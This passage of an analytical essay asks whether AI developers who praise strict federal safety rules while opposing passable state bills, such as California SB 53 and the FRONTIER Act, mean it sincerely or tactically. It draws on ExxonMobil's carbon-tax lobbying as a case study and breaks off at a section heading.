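# Telling sincere from tactical support when AI developers endorse safety rules that cannot pass

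## The choice between a passable rule and a stronger one that may never pass

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have written safety bills for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are mentioned most often. The bills address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human supervising it. Most would make a developer publish its plan for managing such risks and tell the government when something goes wrong. Newer bills add outside audits, and the most ambitious would let a government halt a model.

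Developers lobby on these bills as any industry would, and much of what they say is easy to interpret, but one kind of statement is harder. Suppose a state bill is a few weeks from its final vote, and a developer announces that it supports AI safety rules, and would like stronger ones, but opposes the bill because such rules should come from Congress.

The state bill here is a *passable rule*, meaning a specific bill or regulation with a real chance of taking effect in the current session. The federal law that the developer praises is a *sweeping alternative*, a broader or stricter rule that someone offers in place of the passable one, with much lower odds of adoption. If neither goes through, the law stays as it is, which is the *status quo*. These labels are relative. A proposal with little chance in one session can be the passable rule in the next, and even a strong act of Congress is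 the modest option to someone who wants an international treaty.

Staff in the legislature would like to know whether the company wants the federal law or only wants the state bill gone. They can't tell from the announcement, because a company risks little by praising a law that isn't about to pass, and it could sign the same text whether it would welcome the law or hate it.

### How a company may rank the outcomes

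There are three possible outcomes, and for this purpose a company's motive is the order in which it ranks them.

| Type | Ranking, best to worst | Attitude to the passable rule | Endorsement of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweeping alternative, passable rule, status quo | Accepts it as second best | Sincere |
| 2 | Sweeping alternative, status quo, passable rule | Fights it | Sincere |
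| 3 | Status quo first, both proposals below it | Fights it | Tactical |

All three types of company can issue the same press release. A *sincere endorsement* is public support by a company that prefers the sweeping alternative to the status quo, even if its reasons are entirely selfish. For example, a developer is sincere if it wants one federal law because a dozen state laws would cost it more in legal fees. A *tactical endorsement* is public support for the sweeping alternative by a company that prefers the status quo to both proposals. Only type 3 fits this definition.

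Lobbying against a state bill while praising a federal one is decent evidence that a company is not type 1. Critics tend to treat it as proof of bad faith, but types 2 and 3 both fight the passable rule. The lobbying doesn't show whether the company thinks the state bill is worse than no bill or wants no bill anywhere.

A company's *fallback position*, meaning what it says and does about the passable rule if the sweeping alternative fails, is more informative. Only a type 1 company can comfortably say, "We would rather Congress did this, but if Congress hasn't acted by the end of the session we will back the state bill." Companies rarely need to go that far in a press release, and one that leaves out its fallback position hasn't committed itself to anything.

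(Two further rankings put the passable rule first. A company with either of them can simply support the bill, so the puzzle never comes up.)

Rankings don't show how strongly a company prefers one outcome to another or how likely it thinks each one is, and both can change its behavior. Take a type 1 company that values the federal law at 100, the state bill at 40 and the status quo at 0. Suppose passing the state bill would take the pressure off Congress, so the company can get only one of the two. Holding out for Congress is then worth 100 times the chance that Congress acts. If the company puts that chance at one in ten, holding out is worth 10 and it should take the state bill, but if it puts the chance at one in two, holding out is worth 50 and it should hold out. So a type 1 company may fight a passable rule if it is optimistic enough about the alternative, and a less optimistic observer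 will mistake it for another type.

A tactical company, by contrast, needs an alternative that probably won't pass. Suppose, using invented figures, that the state bill would cost the company 10, the federal law would cost it 50, and praising the federal law would be enough to stop the state bill. The tactic benefits the company only if the federal law has less than a one-in-five chance of passing. Above that, the expected loss from the federal law is greater than the loss avoided by stopping the state bill.

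The points so far apply even without a formal vote between the two proposals. When legislators do vote on a stronger version, it may work as a *killer amendment*, one whose adoption makes a bill fail that would otherwise have passed. Legislators can use or defeat such an amendment through *sophisticated voting*, which means voting against their immediate preference to get a better final outcome.

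### The laws a reader needs to know

Five measures account for most of the American argument.

- **California SB 1047 (2024).** State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made large developers liable for critical harms that their models cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- **California SB 53 (2025).** Wiener's second attempt dropped liability and kept transparency: developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. It has been in force since January 2026.
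- **New York's RAISE Act.** A close relative of SB 53 with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.
- **Illinois SB 315 (2026).** The first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
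- **The federal FRONTIER Act.** A proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would add government-licensed outside verifiers and emergency powers over dangerous models.

The history of the two California bills comes largely from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), which appeared while SB 53 was still changing.

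The FRONTIER Act is the nearest thing to a concrete federal alternative. Its duties grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys one. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit. At $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, it must retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single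 incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model evading control.

On paper, a developer that opposes a state transparency bill and praises the FRONTIER Act is asking for more regulation of itself. It would get that regulation only if Congress passed the act. A clause near the end of the federal bill determines what would happen to the state laws.

### Floors, ceilings and "leave it to Washington"

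*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal *ceiling* prevents them from going further. If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a ceiling would override it and bar every state from setting a deadline shorter than ten days.

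Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use or deploy AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing rules. The sponsors evidently meant the bar to cover laws already on the books, because the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targets. But Section 9 doesn't define "new", and one could read the word as sparing existing laws.

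In June the same two representatives had released an earlier version that went further, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier safety duties were similar and included transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also included a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the language could reach all three state frontier laws.

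Reactions to that draft show how much a preemption clause can change the way people rank a bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because of the preemption. Bullock plainly wants federal safety rules, yet ranked this bill below the status quo. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had a similar objection. It came out in favor after the sponsors narrowed the clause to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill itself regulates, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Preemption can also move a bill up or down a company's ranking. A company may want a federal law mainly for the ceiling it sets on state rules, and by the definition above that wish is sincere.

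"Leave it to Washington" can therefore be a sweeping alternative. A federal law would reach every state at once, and the leading federal bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace, but it is also much harder to pass. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as MultiState reported, so preemption on its own had almost no support there. Regulation has done little better. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. The chiefs of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were then asking for more government oversight, and President Trump was leading the opposition to it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quoted Senator Rick Scott of Florida asking, after a list of other things Congress had failed to do, "So you think we're going to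 get AI done?" It also reported that even narrow attempts at regulation had failed.

A developer that told a state legislature in September to wait for Congress was in practice telling it to wait for a law that might not pass. That doesn't make the advice insincere, and the odds of a federal law have since changed. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act is also still changing. On November 19, Trahan summarized an updated version in a release carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. For a congressional office, a version of that bill may soon be the passable rule, and the alternative that companies praise instead may be something like a global standards body.

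The large developers' current proposals show that a company can take a detailed public position without revealing how it ranks a passable rule against a stronger one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of these developers. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a dangerous release. Google proposes an industry-funded body, under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. Microsoft's 2023 statement calls for a regulator that licenses both models and the data centers that train them. OpenAI would build up the existing federal testing center but doesn't address whether that center could stop a release. Meta rejects any review before release, so there is no support for a stronger rule on that subject to judge as sincere or tactical.

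The statements differ more on state law. Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards in Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI treats state laws as a bridge toward a national standard and says each should include a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. Google takes no explicit position on preemption. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions come closest to a stated fallback, since they imply a view about what should happen while Congress does nothing. But a company can hold a general view about state laws and still oppose every state bill that comes up for a vote.

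### Two other ways to beat a bill

Companies have simpler methods of resisting a rule, and people often lump them together with the tactical endorsement.

One option is to weaken the bill openly. A company asks the author to strike the liability clause, raise the size threshold or extend a 72-hour deadline to 15 days, and says it will drop its opposition in return. Whether or not the changes are good policy, anyone can compare the two drafts and see that they weaken the bill. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 gives an idea of how much a bill can lose between versions, though in that case Wiener left liability out of a new bill after the veto.

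The other is to replace the bill with a weaker one. Calls to "leave it to Washington" need careful reading here, because the company may want a federal law that is nothing like the FRONTIER Act. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome and replace them with a single light national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer that supports that standard wants a law that is broader than a state law and quite possibly softer. Critics accused Anthropic of offering a weaker substitute in October 2026, when a draft federal bill it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic responded that it would revise the draft, according to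 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A careful reader can find the problem with a weaker replacement, or with open weakening, by comparing the two texts. The same comparison makes a tactical endorsement look good, because the rule the company praises really is stronger than the one it is trying to stop.

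## The case that the endorsement is a tactic

Skeptics think companies often praise a strong rule because it has no chance of passing. This is hard to prove, since companies don't publish which outcomes they prefer. The best-documented example is the oil company ExxonMobil, which has said since 2009 that it supports a carbon tax. The record includes the speech announcing that position, years of lobbying disclosures, a lobbyist's remarks to undercover reporters, and company documents that congressional investigators obtained by subpoena.

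### A tax in place of cap-and-trade

In January 2009, President-elect Barack Obama and the Democrats in Congress wanted a cap-and-trade law, in which the government limits total greenhouse-gas emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit. A carbon tax instead sets a price per ton and lets the market determine total emissions.

On January 8 Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told an audience in Washington that he preferred a carbon tax to cap-and-trade (*Exxon Mobil CEO Advocates Carbon Tax*, Tillerson, 2009). He called the tax "a more direct, a more transparent and a more effective approach". He warned that cap-and-trade would create a new "Wall Street" of emissions brokers and need a large bureaucracy to police it. He wanted the tax to be revenue-neutral, offset by cuts in other taxes. He didn't name a rate, a start date or a bill.

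Cap-and-trade was the rule that could pass, and the tax was the sweeping alternative. The tax would have been broad, but nobody could say whether it would have been strict without knowing the rate. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, the main account of the later recording, describes Obama's cap-and-trade plan as the more stringent of the two.

The House passed its cap-and-trade bill, Waxman-Markey, in June 2009. The journalist Steve Coll writes in *Gusher*, an extract from his reporting on Exxon, that the company opposed the bill from the start. Tillerson was still arguing for a carbon tax in a speech on October 1, which the company summarized in *Global Energy Solutions Require New Technology & Free Markets, Says Tillerson* (2009). In the same release, the company complained of "punitive taxes" on oil and gas. Waxman-Markey failed in the Senate in 2010.

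Exxon spent $27.4 million on federal lobbying in 2009, and all the environmental groups together spent $22.4 million, as Mother Jones (2010) reported. Exxon's total includes lobbying on issues other than Waxman-Markey, and companies don't have to break down their lobbying costs by issue, as Oil Change International noted at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Lobbying kings* (2009) found that most of Exxon's effort early that year went into access to drilling sites.

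There is also no good evidence that the endorsement killed the bill. Coll thinks high unemployment probably did the most damage, because it made moderates in both parties nervous about imposing new costs. Democrats had already settled on cap-and-trade, and many Republicans had signed pledges never to raise taxes. Coll calls the carbon tax "irrelevant to the practical discussions" then under way. If he is right, the tax can't have drawn many votes away from the bill.

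Exxon did lobby for the tax. Its lobbyists left slides in congressional offices with a private poll in which Americans preferred it to cap-and-trade. That seems like more work than a talking point requires, although the slides would also have helped a company that only wanted to discredit cap-and-trade. In a Harper's interview about *Private Empire* (2012), Coll said Exxon had done little in practice to advance the tax and that its executives were surely content that it looked implausible. A reviewer of the book in *Democracy* disagreed, writing that Exxon didn't go in for political posturing and that Tillerson had offered what he thought was the most sensible policy.

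The best evidence for the skeptics from these years is a remark that Tillerson made in 2013, when cap-and-trade was no longer a threat. "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today," he said, according to Unearthed, because technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve more. Exxon's chief executive thus came close to publicly ranking the status quo above the tax he had recommended four years earlier, which is the ranking behind a tactical endorsement. He may have changed his mind since 2009, or he may have meant all along that a tax was the better choice only if Congress was determined to pass something.

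### The carbon-dividend plan

Tillerson's successor, Darren Woods, reaffirmed Exxon's support for a revenue-neutral carbon tax in February 2017. In *WRI Welcomes Growing Support For Carbon Tax* (2017), the World Resources Institute asked Exxon to bring its lobbying into line with that position. Exxon was also a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigned for a rising carbon tax with the revenue paid back to the public as dividends. The tax would have replaced much of the existing regulation of carbon emissions, and for a time the plan would also have protected fossil fuel companies from liability for climate harms.

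The liability clause nearly split the council. Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget committees published emails about it in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024). In one, someone at BP reported that Exxon had agreed "at least for now" to a version without the clause. The writer was relieved that neither Exxon nor Microsoft, which disagreed about the clause, would now make a "noisy withdrawal".

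The plan would have replaced existing regulations with a tax, but only if it became law. Until then the regulations stayed in place, and Exxon gained an argument against adding more. If the plan had passed, Exxon would have paid the tax and escaped the rules, so it had a selfish reason to want the plan to pass. This weakens the skeptic's impression that the plan was an attempt to swap real regulations for a tax that would never exist.

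In another BP email in the same report, the writer feared a future federal rule on greenhouse gases from refineries and noted that "we could avoid that rule with a carbon tax". The writer added that the Trump administration wasn't going to write such a rule, so the tax was worth less to BP for the time being. A company that thinks this way may sincerely want the tax under one president and prefer the status quo under the next, without changing the policy page on its website.

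In 2018 Exxon pledged $1 million over two years to the council's lobbying arm. *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* (Volcovici, 2021) reports that Exxon's annual lobbying budget was $12 million, so the pledge equaled about 4 percent of it each year.

Exxon's campaign money mostly went to opponents of the tax. In *To Find Out If ExxonMobil Really Supports a Carbon Tax*, Negin (2021) looked at a July 2018 House resolution that condemned a carbon tax as detrimental to the economy and passed by 229 votes to 180. In that election cycle, Exxon's political action committee gave more than $935,000 to members who voted for the resolution and $109,500 to members who voted against it. Nearly all the votes for the resolution came from Republicans, whom an oil company has plenty of other reasons to support. The donations are therefore good evidence that Exxon cared more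 about other things than about the carbon tax, but weaker evidence that it wanted the tax to fail.

### What McCoy said

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior director in Exxon's Washington office, took a Zoom call with people who claimed to be recruitment consultants looking for a lobbyist for a major client. They were reporters for Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, and they recorded the call. Britain's Channel 4 broadcast the footage on June 30.

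McCoy told them that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans. He said the "cynical side" of him thought Exxon more or less knew this, but that supporting a carbon tax "gives us a talking point" when people ask what the company supports. He called the position an effective "advocacy tool". When the reporter asked whether Exxon had calculated that the tax would never happen, he agreed and said, "Carbon tax is not going to happen."

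McCoy also said Exxon was trying to shrink President Biden's $2 trillion infrastructure plan to roads and bridges, which would remove the climate measures and much of the need for higher corporate taxes. He said the international tax provisions alone would cost Exxon close to a billion dollars. He spoke every week, he said, to the office of Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote the plan needed, and he called the administration's new emissions targets "insane". He also confirmed that Exxon had fought some of the early climate science and had joined "shadow groups" to do it. *Exxon Lobbyist Caught On Video Talking About Undermining Biden's Climate Push*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, quotes him as saying that oil companies usually sent trade-group representatives to congressional hearings to be "the whipping boy".

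Woods condemned the remarks within hours. He said they in no way represented Exxon's position on climate policy, including its "firm commitment" to carbon pricing. He also said that McCoy and a former colleague, whom the reporters had also recorded, had no part in developing that position. McCoy apologized on LinkedIn and said he was embarrassed to have fallen for the deception. Axios carried both statements in *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace*. The Climate Leadership Council expelled Exxon in August, and McCoy had left the company by late September, as Negin reported.

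Press accounts tended to simplify what McCoy had said. Volcovici reported him as saying that Exxon supports the tax because it could never be adopted. In the quotations, he says that the tax won't happen and that backing it is useful, which is a slightly different claim. A company could want a carbon tax, expect never to get one and still find its support useful as a talking point. Axios also quoted him inviting lawmakers to test the company: "Put forth a bill and we'll show you that we'll support that bill." He added that nobody would propose one, because taxes are unpopular.

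Another exchange is harder to interpret. The reporter asked whether being "for something" made it easier to oppose more punitive climate rules. McCoy nodded, but then said Exxon would be in danger if Congress couldn't pass a large bill, because regulators would go after drilling leases, pipelines and royalty rates one at a time. He called this "death by 1,000 cuts". It would be odd for him to worry about this if he thought Exxon gained from having no climate law.

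McCoy also thought he was talking to recruiters, which gave him a reason to sound shrewd, and Woods had good reason to play down McCoy's role. Still, the recording establishes that one of the people who presented Exxon's carbon-tax policy to Congress expected the tax to fail and valued the endorsement as a talking point. We can't tell from it whether the board shared that view in 2021, let alone what Tillerson thought in 2009.

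### What congressional investigators found

The House Oversight Committee questioned the heads of Exxon, Chevron, BP and Shell under oath on October 28, 2021. The same day, its majority staff released *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), a count of what the companies had lobbied on since 2011. Each "instance" in the count is one bill named in one quarterly report by a company or a firm it had hired.

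| Company | Instances of lobbying on legislation, 2011–2021 | Instances on carbon-pricing bills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 3,292 | 18 | 0.55% |
| Chevron | 1,861 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Shell | 904 | 4 | 0.4% |
| BP | 956 | 3 | 0.3% |

Exxon also reported lobbying 74 times against bills to repeal its tax breaks. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, called carbon pricing the most impactful policy available but didn't report lobbying on any carbon-pricing bill.

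The analysis shows that carbon pricing was a low priority, but the staff went too far in saying it confirmed McCoy's admissions. A count of lobbying instances doesn't measure how hard a company worked or show which side it took, and few carbon-pricing bills came close to a vote. Exxon's share was also the highest of the four. The count starts in 2011, so it excludes the fight over Waxman-Markey.

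Accounts also differ on how much Exxon lobbied for the carbon tax. Negin found from the disclosures that its in-house lobbyists hadn't raised the tax with Congress since 2018. The Climate Leadership Council told HuffPost that senior Exxon executives regularly joined it on Capitol Hill to argue for the policy. Both could be true, because a visit by an executive who isn't a registered lobbyist may not appear in the filings.

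In November 2021 the committee subpoenaed the four companies and two trade groups. It released documents in September and December 2022, and Democratic staff published more with the final joint report on April 30, 2024. The report accuses the companies of supporting carbon pricing in public while opposing it in private or paying trade associations to do so.

The clearest support for that charge comes from Shell. In 2018, voters in Washington state were to decide on a carbon tax, a rare case of a carbon price that could pass. A Shell media manager wrote in an email that the company had wanted to remain "a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. Meanwhile, money that Shell had given to a regional trade association was going to the campaign against the tax. When that became public, Shell had to acknowledge its opposition and promised to give the campaign nothing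 more. People at Shell did believe that the measure was badly designed, and a sincere supporter of carbon pricing might have agreed, but that doesn't explain why the company wanted to look neutral.

The documents contain less evidence about Exxon. In a 2019 memo, an Exxon official recommended that an industry climate group delete references to the Paris Agreement from its publications, even though Exxon publicly supported the agreement. The memo shows a similar gap between public and private positions, but on a different policy. The report's section on emissions-reduction policies relies on emails from BP and Shell. The subpoenas covered only documents dated from November 30, 2015 onward, so they could not have produced Exxon's reasons for choosing a carbon tax in 2009. The companies and trade groups also withheld or heavily redacted more than 4,000 documents, according to the staff. In one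 email that was released, Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth (2021), forwarded the Guardian's story about McCoy to two colleagues and asked whether they had seen it.

### How Exxon treated measures that could pass

A company that wants climate action, and says it prefers a tax, should find at least some lesser measures acceptable. Exxon fought the Waxman-Markey bill, though several competitors backed cap-and-trade. Twelve years later it tried to remove the climate provisions from the infrastructure plan. A spokesman told Unearthed that Exxon's lobbying on that plan concerned taxes, but according to McCoy, the narrower bill would have dropped the climate measures too.

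California is a more interesting case because it involved a state rule and Exxon used an argument that AI developers now make. In January 2010 the state was drafting its own cap-and-trade program. Exxon vice president Sherri Stuewer told the regulator that climate policy was better made nationally and internationally than through "a patchwork of individual state or regional level programs" (*ExxonMobil Comments on CARB's Preliminary Draft Regulation for a California Cap-and-Trade Program*, 2010). Exxon was then opposing the national climate bill in the Senate.

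Most of the letter, though, is about how to make the California program work. Exxon proposed a carbon fee on transportation fuels, with the rate tied to the recent price of permits, and said the state should return the revenue by cutting other taxes. It had first suggested the fee in December 2008, a month before Tillerson's speech. The proposal is a fairly detailed fallback position. Exxon also asked for a ceiling on permit prices and argued against a separate standard for low-carbon fuels, so some of its requests would have weakened the state's climate policy. But it made them openly, where the regulator could judge them.

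Methane is the other exception. Exxon publicly opposed the Trump administration's rollback of federal methane rules in 2020 and said it had long favored such rules. The committees' staff dispute the industry's sincerity on methane, but the internal documents they quote on this come from BP, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute. Exxon mostly opposed measures that could pass, but not always.

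### What an observer could have known in 2010

People suspected a tactic immediately. The day after Tillerson's speech, *Exxon CEO Advocates Emissions Tax* (Gold and Talley, 2009) quoted Daniel Weiss of the Center for American Progress, a left-of-center think tank, who said the call for a tax "could be a ploy" because few observers thought it could pass Congress. Environmentalists told reporters much the same that week, according to the Zemo Partnership's *Exxon changes its tune on climate change* (2009). Gold and Talley also quoted Michael Webber, an energy researcher, who thought the speech would give other businesses permission to soften their resistance to carbon policy. The speech alone couldn't show which interpretation was right.

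Robert Bradley, a free-market energy writer who opposed carbon taxes, pointed out in a post a week after the speech that Tillerson had only ranked the tax above cap-and-trade. Tillerson could still have preferred no law at all. Bradley reprinted the post in *Exxon Mobil and the Carbon Tax* (2017), by which time he thought the policy had been public relations.

That article also quotes a New York Times report on a private conversation that outsiders could not have known about in 2010. In October 2008 an outside adviser, Bennett Freeman, urged Exxon to support cap-and-trade and warned that it lacked the credibility to propose a carbon tax "when that's not on the table". Exxon had therefore been told that the tax was unlikely to pass before endorsing it. Exxon's Ken Cohen replied that cap-and-trade would hand a windfall to emissions traders. Tillerson gave the same reason in public three months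 later, which counts a little in Exxon's favor.

An observer in 2010, such as a congressional office, could also have tested Exxon's support by telephoning to ask whether it endorsed the carbon-tax bill that Representative John Larson of Connecticut had introduced in 2009, and if not, what would need to change. Larson's staff told Negin in 2021 that Exxon had never expressed support for the bill. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Brian Schatz had the same experience with their own bill. In August 2016 they wrote to the company to complain that in seven years they had seen "no meaningful evidence" of its support, and that none of its top executives had asked for a meeting.

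The recording therefore added less than the headlines suggested. By 2010 an attentive person could have known that the tax was unlikely to pass, that Exxon was fighting the bill that might pass, and that it had done nothing about the carbon-tax bill in the House. Only the private conversation and Tillerson's later remark were not yet public. Even the recording didn't persuade some supporters of a carbon tax. Joseph Majkut of the Niskanen Center, a center-right think tank, told HuffPost that he had met too many sincere supporters in the industry to believe in a plan for delay directed from the top. Lukas Ross of Friends of the Earth, however, told HuffPost that Exxon "hides behind carbon taxes".

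### The argument in general form

The skeptics' argument also applies outside the oil industry. Any company loses little by praising a rule that won't pass, particularly if it doesn't have to name a figure. Bradley calculated that a tax of $50 a ton would add about 45 cents to a gallon of gasoline, and he doubted that Exxon wanted to see that in a headline. A company that wants neither rule will still offer praise if doing so brings any benefit at all.

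McCoy described the benefit as having an answer to the question "what are you for?" He also liked that the answer put the burden on legislators, who would have to "put up or shut up". A company may also hope to be seen as constructive, although this didn't work especially well for Exxon. According to Coll, a senior Obama adviser still placed it in the "no apologies" camp, well apart from the other big oil companies, because it had opposed the climate bill so firmly.

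Delay may be the most valuable benefit to the company, and it is the hardest to document. While legislators argue over which policy is best, the company operates under existing law, and an undecided legislator can vote against the current bill while claiming to want a better one. Geoffrey Supran, a Harvard researcher who studies Exxon's climate messaging, told Unearthed that Exxon had moved from "denialism to delayism". The motive is plausible, but the Waxman-Markey record doesn't show that the carbon-tax endorsement itself delayed anything.

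An example with invented numbers shows how this argument weakens an endorsement as evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or tactical, and that 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of tactical ones would issue the endorsement. The endorsement then raises the estimated chance that the company is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose somebody introduces a bill that matches the endorsement and the company ignores it, as 30 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of tactical ones would. The estimate falls to 27 percent. Under these assumptions, a legislator learns far more from the company's silence about a real bill than from its endorsement.

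Critics of AI developers see this tactic in statements such as OpenAI's 2024 letter, which opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead. As ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson could praise a carbon tax for years without saying what the rate should be. A developer that praises the FRONTIER Act has less room to be vague, because a legislator can ask about the bill's audits, licensed verifiers and power to suspend a model.

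## The case that the endorsement is sincere

A company would sometimes be better off under the strict rule it praises, though skeptics assume it would be worse off. Support for selfish reasons still counts as sincere, so a defender of the company only has to give a plausible account of what it gains, not show that it is public-spirited.

### What a company gains from a strict rule

The simplest gain for a developer from a federal law is having one law to follow instead of fifty. Suppose, with invented figures, that each state safety law costs a developer $2 million a year and a strict federal law would cost it $20 million. The developer would prefer five state laws, at $10 million, to the federal law, but it would prefer the federal law to fifteen state laws, at $30 million. This only works if the federal law is a ceiling that overrides the state laws, because under a floor, which leaves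 them in place, the developer would pay for both.

A company also gains if the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company. A developer that already tests its models and publishes a safety framework would spend little extra under a law that required both, while a competitor that does neither would have to hire people and perhaps delay a release.

Early supporters often get a say in the text as well. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs". *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) reported that this came only after the bill's author had made changes that Anthropic helped to influence. A company that has helped to shape a bill may well want it to pass, though the bill it supports then differs from the original.

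Finally, managers may be afraid of what their industry is building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of human control over AI as reasons for federal action, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). A frightened manager may still develop AI quickly, because slowing down alone would lose the market to a less careful competitor. That manager has good reason to want a law that slows everyone.

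Managers also answer to owners, who may be less patient. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) found that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. Climate rules impose costs now for gains later, and short-term investors don't expect to hold their shares long enough to benefit. If AI companies behave the same way, a developer's ranking could change when it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed to do so by late October 2026.

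### When a rule hurts rivals more

Economists have long suspected that companies use regulation against each other. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard worked out when this would lead a firm to support climate rules that raise its own costs, then looked for that pattern in the lobbying over Waxman-Markey, the 2009 cap-and-trade bill.

Kennard's model has two firms selling the same product. They first offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who chooses how strict to make the regulation, and then they compete for customers. Each firm has some amount of "green capital", meaning anything that makes it cheaper for the firm to adjust, such as newer machinery or a contract for hydroelectric power. A firm's profit comes out as

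profit = (α + r × γ)² ÷ 9, where γ = 1 ÷ (rival's green capital) − 2 ÷ (own green capital).

Here r is the strictness of the rule, and α is a constant that sets how profitable the market is without a rule. The 2 appears because raising a firm's own costs reduces its sales twice as much as raising its rival's costs by the same amount would increase them. Profit rises with strictness only when γ is positive, which requires the firm to have more than twice its rival's green capital.

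To illustrate how much the size of the gap matters, suppose α is 10, r is 3, and the rival has one unit of green capital.

| Firm's own green capital | Firm's profit with no rule | Firm's profit with the rule | Rival's profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the rule hurts the firm much less than its rival, but the firm still loses money, so it would oppose the rule. A modest head start on compliance isn't enough to make a company want regulation.

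In the aluminum industry, for example, Alcoa supported Waxman-Markey, and it had long-term contracts that supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. In Colorado, local utilities opposed a renewable-energy standard that voters approved in 2004. Xcel Energy, the state's largest electric utility, changed its mind after seeing the standard in operation, because it hurt Xcel's biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, far more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 Xcel joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

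To test the idea more widely, Kennard counted a publicly traded firm as a supporter of Waxman-Markey if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard measured rivals' costs in two ways: by the share of competitors in places that relied heavily on coal power, and by the share in places with coal reserves. A firm whose rivals scored one standard deviation above the average was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill than the typical firm. The coal intensity of a firm's own location made no clear difference. Kennard warns that these are correlations, and the two measures were available for only 2,722 and 531 firms out of more than 8,000. The results still suggest that some companies wanted a strict rule that had a real chance of passing.

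AI developers already face a similar accusation. After Amodei defended Anthropic's record in December 2026, some critics charged that the company wanted strict rules to suppress open-source models that threaten its business, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Fair or not, the charge implies that the company's support is sincere, because a company that hopes to profit from a rule wants it to pass. Critics can't consistently accuse a developer of seeking a law to crush its competitors and also of praising that law only because it will never pass. Whether the competitive motive is strong enough to make a developer want the rule depends on how much developers' compliance costs differ, which outsiders can't easily measure.

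### Preference or accommodation

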